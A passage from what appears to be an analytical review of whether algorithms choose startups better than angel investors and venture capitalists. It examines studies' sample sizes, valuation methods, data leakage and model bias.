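| Overconfidence | 13.77 | 2.06 | 1.26 | −2.41 |
| All three | 22.75 | 2.87 | 3.51 | −20.52 |

Only three of the sixteen groups beat the algorithm. Experienced angels who scored low on loss aversion, overconfidence and local bias earned 22.75% a year, which would turn €10,000 into about €27,900 in five years. Experienced angels with low loss aversion or low overconfidence also did much better than the algorithm. Those with low local bias earned slightly less than it did, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so the researchers concluded that their hypothesis was only partly supported. Every group of inexperienced angels did worse than the algorithm.

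Blohm and colleagues weighted the angels' returns by the amounts invested but counted each startup equally in the algorithm's portfolios. For each side, they chose the method that gave the best result, and they report that other methods led to the same conclusions. They also found a similar pattern when they recalculated the returns with the Sortino ratio, which penalizes large losses.

### How many angels earned 22.75%?

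The study tests these differences on 32,500 cases, although it has only 255 angels. For each portfolio the algorithm built, the researchers randomly drew a real angel's portfolio of the same size. They did this 2,500 times for each of the 13 sizes from 3 startups to 15, so the same angel could appear hundreds of times.

An experienced angel in the study was probably one with at least ten holdings. The study counts 17,500 inexperienced cases and 15,000 experienced ones. At 2,500 cases per portfolio size, those totals match the seven sizes from 3 to 9 and the six from 10 to 15. Luleå University of Technology's *AI or human* (2020), a news page about a shorter version of the study in *Harvard Business Review*, defines the experts as angels with at least ten investments, which supports this reading.

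Few angels on the platform had ten or more holdings. The study reports an average of 4.92. If that average covers the 255 angels, who all had at least three, then at most 69 could have had ten or more. The real number is probably much smaller, because reaching 69 would require nearly all the others to have only three. If the three bias scores were unrelated to one another, about one experienced angel in eight would be low on all three, which is fewer than ten people even if there were 69 experienced angels.

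This changes how certain the result is. The standard error, which measures how much an average is likely to differ from the true figure by chance, is the spread divided by the square root of the number of independent observations. The spread among the experienced low-bias cases was 22.6 points.

| Independent observations | Standard error | Distance between 22.75% and the algorithm's 7.26% |
|---|---|---|
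| 15,000 | 0.2 points | more than 80 standard errors |
| 10 (illustrative) | 7.2 points | about 2 standard errors |

Luck could not explain the gap if the sample were 15,000 independent investors. With only ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true average return would run from about 7% to 39%, which just includes the algorithm's return. The ten could still have been better than the algorithm, but the evidence would be suggestive at best.

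Even ten angels' returns would not be independent, because the angels bought shares in the same companies. If one startup's price had tripled, every portfolio that held it would have gained. The highest return was the same, 67.06%, for experienced angels with low local bias, low loss aversion, low overconfidence, or all three. It probably belongs to a single portfolio that appears in all four groups. The researchers' checks with other return measures don't solve this problem, because each one uses the same few people and the same 51 companies.

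The resampling also overstates the average angel's performance. Because each portfolio size counts equally, the few angels with 10 to 15 holdings make up almost half of the cases. If one angel in ten was experienced, the average across angels would be nearer 0.8% than 2.56%. The typical member of the platform therefore trailed the algorithm by more than the headline gap.

The study also compares every group with the same 7.26%, the algorithm's average over all portfolio sizes. Angels with ten or more holdings should be compared with the algorithm's portfolios of 10 to 15, which may have earned more or less than that. In an earlier test that GoBeyond describes, the St. Gallen researchers' algorithm chose among the network's deals from 2013 to 2017. It earned over 40% a year on average, but its return fell sharply as portfolios grew, and with seven or more holdings the angels did much better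 than the algorithm. If the later algorithm behaved the same way, experienced angels beat it by more than the study reports. But the fall from over 40% to 7.26% between two tests by the same group also shows how strongly such returns depend on the deals and the method.

### Gains on paper

Most of these returns are estimates. The researchers calculated yearly growth from the share price an angel paid to the platform's estimate of the price at the end of the study. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later studies use only money from actual sales.

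GoBeyond's report explains how such estimates work. If someone has bought the startup, the shares are worth what the buyer paid. If a third party has recently made a serious offer, the valuer averages it with the price of the last funding round, but doesn't go above the offer. If the startup has just raised a significant sum, the price in that round applies. If it is in distress and can't raise money, the shares are worth whatever shareholders would get from its assets.

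By the end of 2017, GoBeyond's members had seen seven companies exit and still held shares in 64, according to Startupticker's *Go Beyond insights on Angel Portfolio Returns 2018* (2018). A year later, nine companies had been sold, ten had failed and 79 were still active. The study's cut-off, June 2018, is between those dates, so if the platform is GoBeyond, the study's results rest largely on companies that had not yet been sold or failed.

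The method can favour early investments. Suppose an angel buys seed shares at €1 and the startup raises its next round 18 months later at €2 a share. The angel's IRR is 59%, even though nobody has offered to buy the angel's shares. GoBeyond reports that in 2018 its members' early-stage deals had a median valuation of 6.9 million Swiss francs, against 19.5 million for later-stage deals, so a startup that moves from one stage to the next probably gives its first investors a large paper gain. The study defines angels with "low loss aversion" as those who bought early, so their high returns may partly reflect when it valued their shares.

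Early buying can't be the whole explanation. Among inexperienced angels, those who bought early earned 0.81% and those who bought later lost 0.45%, a difference of little more than a point. Among experienced angels, the difference was almost 16 points. If early shares always looked good on paper, the inexperienced angels should have gained as well. One possible explanation is that a portfolio of ten or more early startups is more likely to include a big winner than a portfolio of three or four.

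Yearly growth rates also exaggerate gains on short holdings. The best portfolio of an inexperienced angel shows an IRR of 349%. Shares that slightly more than doubled in six months would produce that figure, because the formula compounds the same gain over the next six.

Blohm and colleagues got similar results after removing every venture whose valuation hadn't changed since the purchase. But a startup can be repriced upwards and still fail later, and only a longer study would show how often that happened.

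### A list that people had already filtered

The algorithm chose only from the 51 ventures that angels had already funded after screening, live pitches and due diligence, not from all 623 that pitched. Its 7.26% therefore reflects both human selection and a survival forecast. If it had picked from every applicant, it might have invested in startups that a deal leader would have rejected after one phone call, or in good ones that the angels missed. Nobody can say which, because of the selective-labels problem.

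Using the wider list, the researchers trained the algorithm on 400 ventures and let it choose from 40 others, including some that had been refused. It picked ventures with a known positive IRR more often than random choice would have, and ventures with a negative IRR less often. This is some evidence that the algorithm can sort good deals from bad, but it is weaker than it looks because funding helps startups survive, so an algorithm that is good at spotting survivors will tend to pick funded ones.

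The algorithm also learned from outcomes that the angels couldn't have known when they made their decisions. To guard against leakage in the inputs, Blohm and colleagues used only facts from before a venture's founding and tweets from its first year, but they didn't separate the training outcomes by date. An angel who weighed a deal in 2014 was therefore compared with an algorithm that had learned from startups that failed in 2016 or 2017. The algorithm could also rank all 51 deals at once, while an angel had to accept or refuse each deal as it came up over four and a half years.

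The angels had information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers describe the two as having the same information, since the platform gives members a standard set of facts about each venture. But members also watched the founders pitch, met to discuss the deals and could rely on the deal leader's investigation. Any of these might have provided the valid outside knowledge that the lens model requires, and the study can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of low bias.

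The comparison also can't show that human experts would beat a good model. The algorithm was trained on 572 ventures, ranked survival barely better than chance, and was judged on returns, which it had never been trained to predict. Blohm and colleagues expect experienced, unbiased angels to remain the benchmark for more capable machines too, but they tested only one weak algorithm.

### Did experience or restraint earn the returns?

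The study measures an angel's experience by the number of companies they had bought into on the platform by the end of the period. An angel with twelve holdings in 2018 had none when choosing the first, but the returns on their early choices still count as those of an experienced investor.

The number of holdings an angel has also reflects diversification and perhaps wealth. Antretter, Sirén and colleagues (2020), in *Should business angels diversify their investment portfolios to achieve higher performance?*, followed 142 members of an angel platform from 2013 to 2017 and found that returns rose and fell with the number of industries in a portfolio. Spreading too widely lowered returns, but less so for angels at the centre of a network of industry specialists. Comparing angels with three holdings to angels with twelve therefore mixes the effect of experience with those of diversification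 and contacts.

Reinvestment is another difference. GoBeyond reports that its members put more into follow-on rounds of companies that are already doing well as they gain experience, and that these rounds may bring higher yearly returns than first investments. The company sells such investments, so its claim needs independent support. If it is right, some of the advantage of experienced angels comes from reinvesting in companies they already know.

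Experienced angels may also be better at choosing which investors to copy. Gustafsson's *How business angels influence each other's investment decisions* summarises a later study of more than 77,000 decisions by 469 members of an American angel network. Two of the study's authors also worked on the comparison with the algorithm. Inexperienced angels tended to follow other newcomers into a startup, which wasn't linked to higher returns. Experienced angels paid more attention to whether existing investors were investing again, which was linked to better results. Blohm and colleagues name herding as a bias they didn't measure.

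The researchers got similar results when they measured experience by months in the network instead of number of investments. They also checked whether unsuccessful angels had quit and left only the lucky ones in the experienced group, and found that past returns predicted neither further investment nor later success. The lack of a link between past returns and later success is a problem for the study's main claim, because if some angels have a lasting skill, their past returns should help predict their later ones. Four and a half years of estimated valuations may be too noisy to reveal that link, but the 22.75% depends on the same valuations.

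The weakest part of the claim is that these angels curbed their biases. The researchers write of investors who "managed to suppress their cognitive biases", but they computed only one set of bias scores from each angel's finished portfolio, so they did not observe anyone suppressing a bias. An angel with a low score may have overcome a bias, never had it, or lived in a country with few startups on the platform. To detect suppression, a study would have to measure the same people before and after they gained experience, or train some of them and not others.

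The published averages also give little sign that experience reduces bias. Working back from them suggests that experienced angels accounted for about seven in eight of the cases with high scores on all three measures, but fewer than four in ten of those with low scores on all three. These shares are approximate because the medians may have differed between the study's tables, and the overconfidence score rises with the number of holdings. But if experience taught angels to control the tendencies the study measured, experienced angels should account for a larger share of the low-scoring cases than of the high-scoring ones.

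Blohm and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Their data cover only investments on this platform, so an angel with three holdings there might have thirty elsewhere. Most of the angels and companies were European, and customs and laws differ in other markets. The researchers also suggest training an algorithm directly on returns once enough startups have produced them.

### Was the algorithm unbiased?

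Blohm and colleagues treat the algorithm as a mostly unbiased benchmark. That is fair in the sense that it didn't prefer startups from its own country, bet extra on favourites or avoid young companies out of fear. But a model can also make errors that disadvantage a group of founders, and the three bias measures would not detect them.

The *Harvard Business Review* version, *Do Algorithms Make Better — and Fairer — Investments Than Angel Investors?*, addresses this question. According to Luleå University of Technology, where co-author Malin Malmström works, the researchers found that angels, especially novices, tended to pass over women and founders with a foreign background. Malmström warned that the algorithm also had built-in bias. If investors had refused to fund women in the past and the women's companies had developed poorly as a result, the algorithm would repeat that pattern.

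This can happen even when the model predicts survival and never sees a founder's gender. Suppose investors fund 40% of one group of founders and 20% of another, equally able group, and that 80% of funded startups survive against 50% of the others. Survival is then 62% in the first group (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50%) and 56% in the second. A model trained on these outcomes will treat anything typical of the second group, such as a certain industry or a small starting capital, as a sign of failure. Starting capital was the second most important predictor in the St. Gallen algorithm.

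Levy and Liguori (2021) replied to both versions of the study in *Algorithms and venture investment decisions*. They agree that investors should counteract their biases and hone their intuition, but they challenge the study's assumptions about algorithms. They argue that bias in people and in algorithms can be open or hidden and often comes from the wider system, so designers' good intentions don't remove it. Their reply does not address the study's returns.

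The danger is greater when a model learns from funding decisions, as many startup models do. Cassion, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Investors Embrace Gender Diversity, Not Female CEOs*, trained several kinds of model on more than 48,000 companies in the Crunchbase database to predict whether a startup would reach a priced round, in which investors buy shares at an agreed valuation. Of the facts about the founders, the chief executive's gender was the most important to the predictions, ahead of whether the founders had attended a top university or had sold a company before.

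That result doesn't prove discrimination, because gender may stand in for other differences between startups. The smaller number of women founders doesn't explain everything either, since among startups that had raised money, teams led by men raised the highest average amount in 18 of 20 industries. Whatever the cause, an investor who used such a model to choose startups would favour male chief executives because earlier investors had done so. The model's high accuracy would conceal the problem, because the model would be predicting investors' behaviour correctly.

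In 2018, Amazon dropped an experimental tool for screening job applications after its own audits found gender bias, according to *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025).

Whether a model shows such bias can depend on how it is tested. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, gave 14 language models 600 requests for financial help in which the requester's apparent race and gender varied. The models favoured minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of those groups when they ranked the same kind of requests side by side. The requests came from people in need, not startups, but an angel platform also has to choose between scoring each venture alone and ranking a batch, and a model that passes a fairness test in one format could fail it in the other.

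## Have other studies found that models choose startups better than people do?

Blohm and colleagues compared one weak algorithm with one group of angels, and most other comparisons have favoured the model, though often by a small margin. Since 2000, researchers have tested models against VCs, analysts who review inventions for a living, and the judges of a business competition. Few of them measured what an investor would have earned.

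### A formula built from VCs' own criteria

Zacharakis and Meyer (2000), in *The potential of actuarial decision models*, asked 53 practising VCs to judge whether each of 50 ventures would succeed or fail. They then entered the same information into two models. One used the factors that VCs had named as most important to a good investment and weighted them equally, according to Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*. One VC matched this model's accuracy, and none beat it. Roure and Keeley had developed the other model by looking for the facts that best separated success from failure among 36 high-technology ventures. It beat more than half the VCs. Dawes's argument about small samples may explain why it did worse than the equal-weights model.

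Zacharakis and Meyer give the usual explanation, the models' consistency. A VC who already knows the founder, for example, may overlook a weak product.

Åstebro and Koehler's study is better evidence that the equal-weights model beat the VCs than of how far it beat them. The study reports 60% accuracy for the model and average accuracies between 17.1% and 39.5% for the VCs. Someone who is right 17% of the time on a yes-or-no question could reach 83% by reversing every answer, so either these VCs read the clues backwards or the scoring required more than a yes-or-no answer. The model's 60% also comes from only 50 ventures, so its margin of error is about 14 points either way.

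The models and the VCs had the same facts, so the test fairly compared how well each combined them. It was less like real investing, because the VCs couldn't meet a founder or call a customer. But it does resemble the first screening, and Zacharakis and Meyer recommend using the models at that stage. Their measure of success is less suited to investors, because it counts a modest success the same as a huge one.

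### The Canadian analysts

The people who came closest to matching a model were analysts, typically engineers, rather than investors. They worked at the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, which reviewed more than 13,000 ideas for new products between 1976 and 2000. Inventors paid a fee to learn whether their idea was worth pursuing. In each review, which took five to seven hours, an analyst rated the idea on 37 points, such as potential sales, development risk and legal protection, marking each as very good, moderate or critically flawed. The analyst then chose an overall grade from A (develop it) to E (stop) without using a formula, and presented it to colleagues for criticism.

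Åstebro and Koehler surveyed the inventors by telephone to learn whether they had ever sold the product. They treated a grade of A, B or C as a forecast that the idea would reach the market. They built two models from the analysts' marks, one that imitated the analysts' verdicts and one that predicted actual sales. They fitted both to ideas from 1989–93 and tested them on ideas from 1994–2001.

| Share of forecasts that were right | 559 ideas, 1989–93 | 465 ideas, 1994–2001 |
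|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| Model of the analysts | 78.2% | 72.0% |
| Model fitted to sales | 80.5% | 66.2% |
| Forecasting failure every time | 89.3% | 91.4% |

The analysts beat both models on the later ideas, which is rare in this kind of research, but rejecting every idea would have scored higher. The analysts had also become more cautious. They gave a favourable grade to 148 of the 559 earlier ideas but only 76 of the 465 later ones. The success rates for each grade imply that about 14 of those 76 reached the market, out of 40 later successes in total. In the earlier period, the analysts had found 45 of 60.

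Åstebro and Koehler set the cut-off of the model fitted to sales so that it identified about three quarters of the earlier successes, and the model of the analysts identified the same share. With those cut-offs, both models probably recommended many more of the later ideas than the analysts did and so lost accuracy. The analysts' lead of 81% to 66% is therefore weak evidence that they were better at telling good ideas from bad.

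On the earlier ideas, the analysts seem to have done about as well as the model. They came within two points of it, even though it had the advantage of being fitted to those same ideas. Their procedure probably helped by controlling noise. They marked each item before choosing an overall grade, and colleagues could challenge the result. The model of the analysts' judgments reproduced 90% of their verdicts, so they were judging fairly consistently.

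The analysts gained nothing by departing from the model that imitated them. The two disagreed on 56 of the earlier ideas. Of the ideas that only the analysts favoured, 9% reached the market, compared with 11% of those that only the model favoured. Both figures are close to the 10.7% base rate. In lens model terms, the analysts had high consistency but a C close to zero.

They were also too optimistic. The senior analyst expected fewer than one idea in ten to succeed, yet more than one in four received a favourable grade. Åstebro and Koehler attribute this to judging each idea on its details and neglecting how rarely such ideas succeed. This did little harm to the ranking of ideas, but it would have misled an inventor who took a good grade to mean that success was likely.

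Åstebro and Elhedhli (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Simple Decision Heuristics*, found a rule that described the analysts' thinking better than a weighted sum did. It counts an idea's good and bad marks separately, and the idea has to pass on both counts. The rule reproduced 91.8% of the analysts' correct forecasts and correctly predicted 86.0% of outcomes when tested on later ideas. If those were mostly the same ideas as in the table, the rule was about five percentage points more accurate than the analysts but less accurate than forecasting failure every time.

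The models used the same marks as the analysts, who had produced them. The models could therefore replace only the last step of the five to seven hours of work, in which the analyst turned 37 marks into a grade. Similarly, a model could replace the final judgment of the doctors Dawes described, but not their examination of the tissue samples.

An idea counted as a success if it reached the market, which is a low bar for an investor because a single sale was enough. Among the ideas that reached the market, the inventors' median return was 26% for those graded A or B, −13.2% for those graded C and −28.5% for those graded D. The grades therefore gave some indication of returns as well as sales. The inventors knew their grades, which may have led some to persist and others to give up, but Åstebro and Koehler cite an estimate that this effect was small.

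### Working through a checklist

The Critical Factor Assessment, which also comes from the Canadian Innovation Centre, cuts the list to eight factors. Andrew Maxwell refined it as a tool for judging early-stage ventures. *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI* (Katcharovski, 2026) describes it as a rule that eliminates a venture for a poor grade on any one factor.

The table grades two invented startups on the eight factors. Kelpie makes a sensor that warns fish farms when oxygen runs low, and Larch sells appointment software to dentists. A is good, B is fair and C is poor.

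| Factor | Question | Kelpie | Larch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and benefits | Is the product better than what customers use now? | A | B |
| Readiness | Is it ready to sell? | A | B |
| Market size | Are there enough customers? | A | B |
| Barriers to entry | Would rivals find it hard to copy? | A | B |
| Supply chain | Are suppliers and distributors in place? | C | B |
| Entrepreneurial experience | Have the founders done this before? | A | A |
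| Financial expectations | Are the forecasts and the request for money realistic? | B | B |
| Adoption | Is there evidence that customers will buy? | B | B |

The elimination rule rejects Kelpie because its only maker of waterproof casings has just closed, and keeps Larch, which has only one strength but no serious weakness. An equal-weights rule that scores an A as 1, a B as 0 and a C as −1 reverses the order, giving Kelpie 4 points and Larch 1. A counting rule that requires at least three good marks and at most one bad mark also picks Kelpie over Larch.

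The rules differ in whether a strength can make up for a flaw. Elimination makes sense when a flaw is fatal and nobody can fix it. It is also quick, because the evaluator can stop at the first C. But Kelpie might find another supplier within a month, and then elimination would have rejected the better company.

Elimination is also sensitive to noise. If an evaluator wrongly gives a sound factor a C one time in ten, a startup with no flaws passes all eight checks only 43% of the time (0.9^8). Under the equal-weights rule, the same error lowers a startup's score by one or two points. Such errors are likely because grading involves judgement. Katcharovski found that trained evaluators who graded the same pitches agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.465.

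Katcharovski reports that the assessment has predicted outcomes more accurately than investors' own decisions, but this claim comes from a thesis that Maxwell supervised, so it needs independent support. In Katcharovski's own test, language models filled in the checklist for 600 pitches on the American television show *Shark Tank*. The test measured only how well the checklist predicted which pitches won a deal, not how the companies did afterwards.

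### One-page profiles and 77,279 companies

In *Human Versus Computer*, Retterath trained several machine learning models on 77,279 early-stage European companies to predict success or failure over three to five years, and chose gradient-boosted trees to compare with investors. In an online survey, 111 VC professionals read one-page profiles of ten companies and picked the five most promising. Given the same information, the model did 25% better than the median VC and 29% better than the average one.

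These percentages probably describe a lead of about one company. If the score was the number of good picks out of five, the only whole numbers that give a 25% lead are five for the model and four for the median VC. If exactly five of the ten companies had succeeded, a random choice would find all five only once in 252 tries, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the model's score. With 111 participants, Retterath could measure the average VC's performance on these ten profiles quite precisely, but ten other profiles might have produced a larger lead, or none.

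The model and the VCs had the same information about the startups, but the test was narrow. The model had its natural advantage of having learned from tens of thousands of outcomes, while the VCs had to decide without meetings, references or knowledge of who else was investing. They also had nothing at stake, unlike the VCs whose real investments *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025) compared with a model's forecasts. Success was measured as a yes or no, so the result supports using a model to shorten a long list more than it supports letting one pick investments. Retterath draws the same conclusion and recommends that VCs spend their time on the startups that remain.

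### A competition that was hard to predict

The largest of these contests that measured profits was in Nigeria. In 2011, the government-backed YouWiN! competition received 23,844 applications from people aged 40 or under who wanted to start or expand a business. The organisers chose 6,000 for a short course, and 4,517 of them submitted a business plan. The 1,200 winners received grants averaging almost $50,000.

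Twenty judges, including business owners and advisers to Nigerian firms, scored the plans out of 100. They spent 30 to 45 minutes on each plan, more than 2,200 hours in total. McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* compares the scores with survival, jobs, sales and profits three years later. It analyses winners and non-winners separately because the grants had helped the winners survive and grow.

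Among non-winners, the judges' overall scores had no significant relation to any of the four outcomes. Among winners, the scores were related only to the number of employees, and that weak relation was no longer significant after McKenzie and Sansone controlled for the size of the grant. The judges' mark for the owner's ability to manage predicted all four outcomes among non-winners, but the overall score combined it with nine other marks, which made the score less predictive.

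The economists' models used a few facts about the owners, such as age, gender, business sector and ability. The machine-learning models could use 566. McKenzie and Sansone fitted every model on 80% of the firms and tested it on the other 20%.

| Forecasts of which non-winners would be in business after three years | Share right |
|---|---|
| Making the same forecast for every firm | 58.8% |
| Judges' scores | No better than 58.8% |
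| One test of abstract reasoning | 67.1% |
| Economists' models | 63.9% and 67.1% |
| Three machine-learning methods | 60.2% to 66.2% |

A test with twelve visual puzzles did as well as any model. The machine-learning methods gained little from the extra facts, because the facts they relied on most were largely the ones that economists had already chosen. Training them on more than about 600 firms also did little to improve their accuracy, although millions might have made a difference.

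Investors care more about finding the best firms than about survival, so McKenzie and Sansone also tested how well each method found the top 10%. The judges found 13% to 16% of those firms with their highest scores, and the models typically found about 20%. Random choice would find 10%. One machine-learning method found a third of the firms that would employ the most people. Each test group had about 210 firms, with 21 in the top tenth, so the judges found about three of them and a typical model about four.

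McKenzie and Sansone then imagined an investor who backed the top tenth of firms in each method's ranking and received a share of the profits. Among non-winners, the judges' picks earned twice as much as random picks, and most models' picks earned three to four times as much. Among winners, the judges' picks earned less than random picks, while the models' picks earned about twice as much as random picks and the reasoning test's picks four times as much. This is the closest any of these contests came to measuring an investor's return. The margins of error overlapped, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

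The judges and the models also had different information. The judges read plans averaging 13,000 words, with the applicants' names removed, while the models used forms and surveys without the text of the plans. Some of the models' lead came from age and gender, which the judges couldn't see and a competition could not fairly use, but the models still did better after McKenzie and Sansone removed both. The researchers also gave the reasoning test in surveys after the competition, and assumed that ability had stayed the same. That is plausible, but the test was not available to the judges, and nobody took it with money at stake.

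Part of the difficulty is that the people being judged had already been filtered. Only 5.5% of young Nigerians had been to university, compared with 64% of those invited to the course. Once nearly everyone has passed the same filter, the traits it selects for no longer help to tell good firms from bad. An investor who sees only startups recommended by trusted contacts has the same problem.

### Knowledge that the recorded facts miss

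Experts can sometimes add information to the recorded facts. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015) tested this in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, using 652 ventures from a mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When a founder joined, a staff member wrote a short, neutral summary of the idea and sent it to every active mentor. Most of the mentors had founded or run companies, and they replied if they wanted to work on the idea. The researchers counted the replies for each venture and checked which ventures later had regular sales.

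The founders never learned how many mentors had volunteered, and each venture started with only two to four mentors regardless of that number. Popular ideas therefore got little extra help, which removes most of the self-fulfilling effect that complicates studies of funded startups.

About 22.4% of the ventures reached regular sales. That rate was about 3.8 percentage points higher when mentors' interest was one standard deviation higher, or roughly four more volunteers, after controlling for the venture's industry, patents, academic origins and legal status, along with a few facts about the founder. The mentors were therefore picking up something in the summaries that these facts didn't capture, which suggests a positive C in the lens model.

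The later version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), covers 537 ventures and 251 experts. The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer websites and apps, or business software. Scott and colleagues suggest that a company built on a patent or research usually sells roughly what its founders first described, while a software company can change its product cheaply and may succeed with a different one.

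The mentors may predict better as a group than they would individually. In the 2015 analysis, ventures in the research-heavy industries had on average about 30 mentors from their own industry and 110 from others, and only the interest of mentors from other industries predicted sales. Averaging many independent opinions cancels much of the noise in them, so the larger group had an advantage regardless of what its members knew. A single angel investor reading the same summary would probably do worse.

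Scott and colleagues didn't compare the mentors with a model, and a model that used the text of the summaries might have found the same clues. Reaching regular sales also doesn't mean that a venture earned its investors a return. Among the ventures that angels or VCs went on to fund, mentors' interest no longer predicted which would reach regular sales, so it would have been little help to an investor choosing among them.

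### How much better are the picks?

These contests have different base rates of success, so accuracy is less useful than the ratio of the picks' success rate to that of random picks. In Canada, success means that the inventor sold the product at all, while in Nigeria it means that the firm finished in the top tenth for profits or employees.

| Who picked | Success rate of random picks | Success rate of their picks | Gain |
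|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts, 1989–93 | 10.7% | 30% | 2.8 times |
| Model fitted to those same ideas | 10.7% | 32% | 3.0 times |
| Canadian analysts, 1994–2001 | 8.6% | 18% | 2.1 times |
| Nigerian judges | 10% | 13% to 16% | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| Typical Nigerian model | 10% | About 20% | About 2 times |

The Canadian model's figure is inflated because the researchers fitted the model to the same ideas it was picking from. On this evidence, good methods double or triple the success rate, whether a person or a model applies them. If an investor's random picks would succeed 2% of the time, tripling that rate would still leave 47 of every 50 picks failing.

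The models most clearly outperformed individual VCs working from short written descriptions. They had a negligible or no advantage over the Canadian analysts, who worked through a long list of points and discussed each verdict. Simple models also did well against complicated ones. Equal weights beat a formula drawn from 36 ventures, and twelve puzzles did as well as machine learning with 566 facts. An investor could therefore get most of the benefit by starting with a short, consistent scoring rule.

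Neither the models nor the people did well at ranking the Nigerian finalists or the funded MIT ventures, which had all passed a demanding filter. Angels usually choose from a similarly filtered group.

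## Do venture capitalists make mistakes that a model could foresee?

The VCs in Zacharakis and Meyer's contest and in Retterath's survey judged written descriptions, with no money at stake. Two other studies use investments that VCs actually made to test which ones a model could have marked as poor at the time. Good evidence of mistakes would be funded startups that looked weak beforehand, on facts the investors could have seen, and that did badly as a group. A single startup's failure isn't evidence of a mistake, because most startups fail and a good bet can lose.

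### Ranking startups that investors have already judged

The researcher trains a model on an older group of startups, using facts from before investors decided, and ranks a younger group by the model's scores. The researcher then checks which of the younger startups received money.

This can show that VCs funded bad startups or that they missed good ones. The first mistake is much easier to prove because the results of funded startups are on record. Suppose VCs fund 20 of 1,000 startups, 8 of the 20 rank in the model's lower half, and those 8 lose most of the money. The researcher can then say that the VCs would have done better without them. Missed startups are harder to prove because of the selective-labels problem and because some of the founders may not have wanted investors.

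### Investments in American accelerator startups

Davenport (2022), in *Essays on Imperfect Humans and Imperfect Algorithms*, looked only for bad picks. He used PitchBook, a commercial database of private investments, to follow 16,054 startups that had been through one of the 100 most active accelerators and incubators between 2009 and 2016. An accelerator gives young companies a little money, advice and contacts, usually in return for shares. About a third of the startups (5,440) raised a total of more than $9.3 billion in early-stage money within two years.

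The model used gradient-boosted trees, and its inputs were each startup's finances, its deal terms with the accelerator, the chief executive's biography and a company description. Success meant going public, being sold, or raising a late funding round at a higher price within five years, and 9% of the funded startups achieved it. Davenport trained the model on startups that had finished their programme before 2014 and tested it on those from 2014 to 2016. About 5% of the lowest-scoring funded startups succeeded. The success rate rose with the score, but the text has an unfilled "X" in place of the top group's figure.

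Davenport then estimated that VCs gained 79% on their investments, 15 percentage points more than the S&P 500 share index over the same period. Individual investors did worse than VCs. When he replaced the lower-ranked half of the investments with the index, the return improved by 7 to 41 percentage points according to one passage, and by up to ten according to another. He concludes that about half the investments were predictably bad and cost investors over $900 million.

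"Predictably bad" here means worse than shares or bonds, so such an investment can still make money. If the two halves of the portfolio held equal sums, a ten-point improvement implies that the lower half gained 44% while the index gained 64%. The $900 million figure looks high because it is about ten points of the full $9.3 billion, but the return calculations cover only $6.25 billion. Ten points of that would be $625 million.

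To check whether luck explained the result, Davenport redrew the sample 2,000 times, and the more selective strategy won in over 95% of the draws. But returns didn't rise steadily from the lowest-ranked fifth of startups to the highest, which he takes as a sign that deal terms matter too. Recorded shutdowns and bankruptcies also didn't become rarer as scores rose. Davenport admits that this could be fatal to the model if the records were reliable, but he suspects that when promising startups close, the closure is more likely to be recorded.

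Davenport's treatment of missing values favours the index. It gives a value of zero to every startup that had no late-stage deal within five years or whose price at that deal was unknown, so a healthy company that hadn't needed to raise more money counts as a total loss. The cut-off of one half also seems to come from comparing different cut-offs on the test years, but an investor would have had to choose one in advance.

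### Were the facts really from before the decision?

Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, object that PitchBook shows what is known about a company now, not what VCs knew when they invested. If they are right, the model may have used information that VCs didn't have at the time. Davenport, however, writes that PitchBook attaches the financial figures and the chief executive's details to each deal as they stood when it was made. He writes that only the company description is current, and reports that his results hold without it.

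His own summary figures give some support to the objection. The startups that went on to raise early-stage money had average revenue of $167 million when they entered the accelerator, against $8 million for the others. Few companies with such sales would need an accelerator. A few typing errors or unusually large companies could produce that average, but so could later figures mixed into the early records.

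Blank entries may also leak later information into the model. PitchBook had the chief executive's education for 84% of the startups that raised early-stage money and 64% of those that didn't, and Davenport let the model use blanks as a predictor. If PitchBook's staff research founders more thoroughly once a company attracts attention, blanks partly reflect what happened later. Dropping the company descriptions wouldn't remove this leak.

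Even with correctly dated records, Davenport's model had the same advantage over investors as the algorithm in the study of 255 angels, because it was trained on outcomes that came after the investors' decisions. A startup that left its accelerator in 2013 had until 2018 to succeed, but an investor choosing in 2014 could have known the five-year results only of startups that finished in 2009, the first year in the data.

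### All kinds of new companies in France

Lyonnet and Stern looked for missed winners as well as bad picks. They used 121,936 companies from the French statistical office's 1998, 2002, 2006 and 2010 surveys of people who had just registered a company. Founders answer 47 questions about themselves, their reasons for starting, their plans, their customers and their sources of money, including VCs. Tax records give the later revenue of almost every company, including those that VCs ignored, whose results PitchBook can't supply.

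The study starts with what ideal investors would do. Each startup has recorded facts, x, and other qualities, z, that only investors can see. R(x, z) is the startup's percentile rank by expected return. If VCs have money for a share s of all startups, they should fund the top s%, which means every startup with

R(x, z) > 1 − s

Real VCs may set a different bar for different startups:

R(x, z) > 1 − s + Δ(x, z)

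Δ is the error in the bar. About 0.3% of the French companies in the test group received VC money, so the right bar is the 99.7th percentile. If Δ is −0.10 for some type of founder, those founders get money from the 89.7th percentile upwards and take places from better startups. Nobody can observe R, so Lyonnet and Stern replace it with M(x), the startup's rank according to a model that uses only the recorded facts. They then check whether startups that only the model picked went on to outperform startups that only VCs picked.

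The model, again gradient-boosted trees, predicted revenue five years after founding. Lyonnet and Stern chose revenue because it is available for all companies and is related to the price buyers pay. They would have preferred to predict investors' returns, but these exist only for funded companies. Whether a company was sold or went public was a poor substitute because VCs help to arrange those exits. Among French and American companies with known exit prices, the median company in the top 1% by revenue was at the 96th percentile by price, though that figure comes from only 53 companies.

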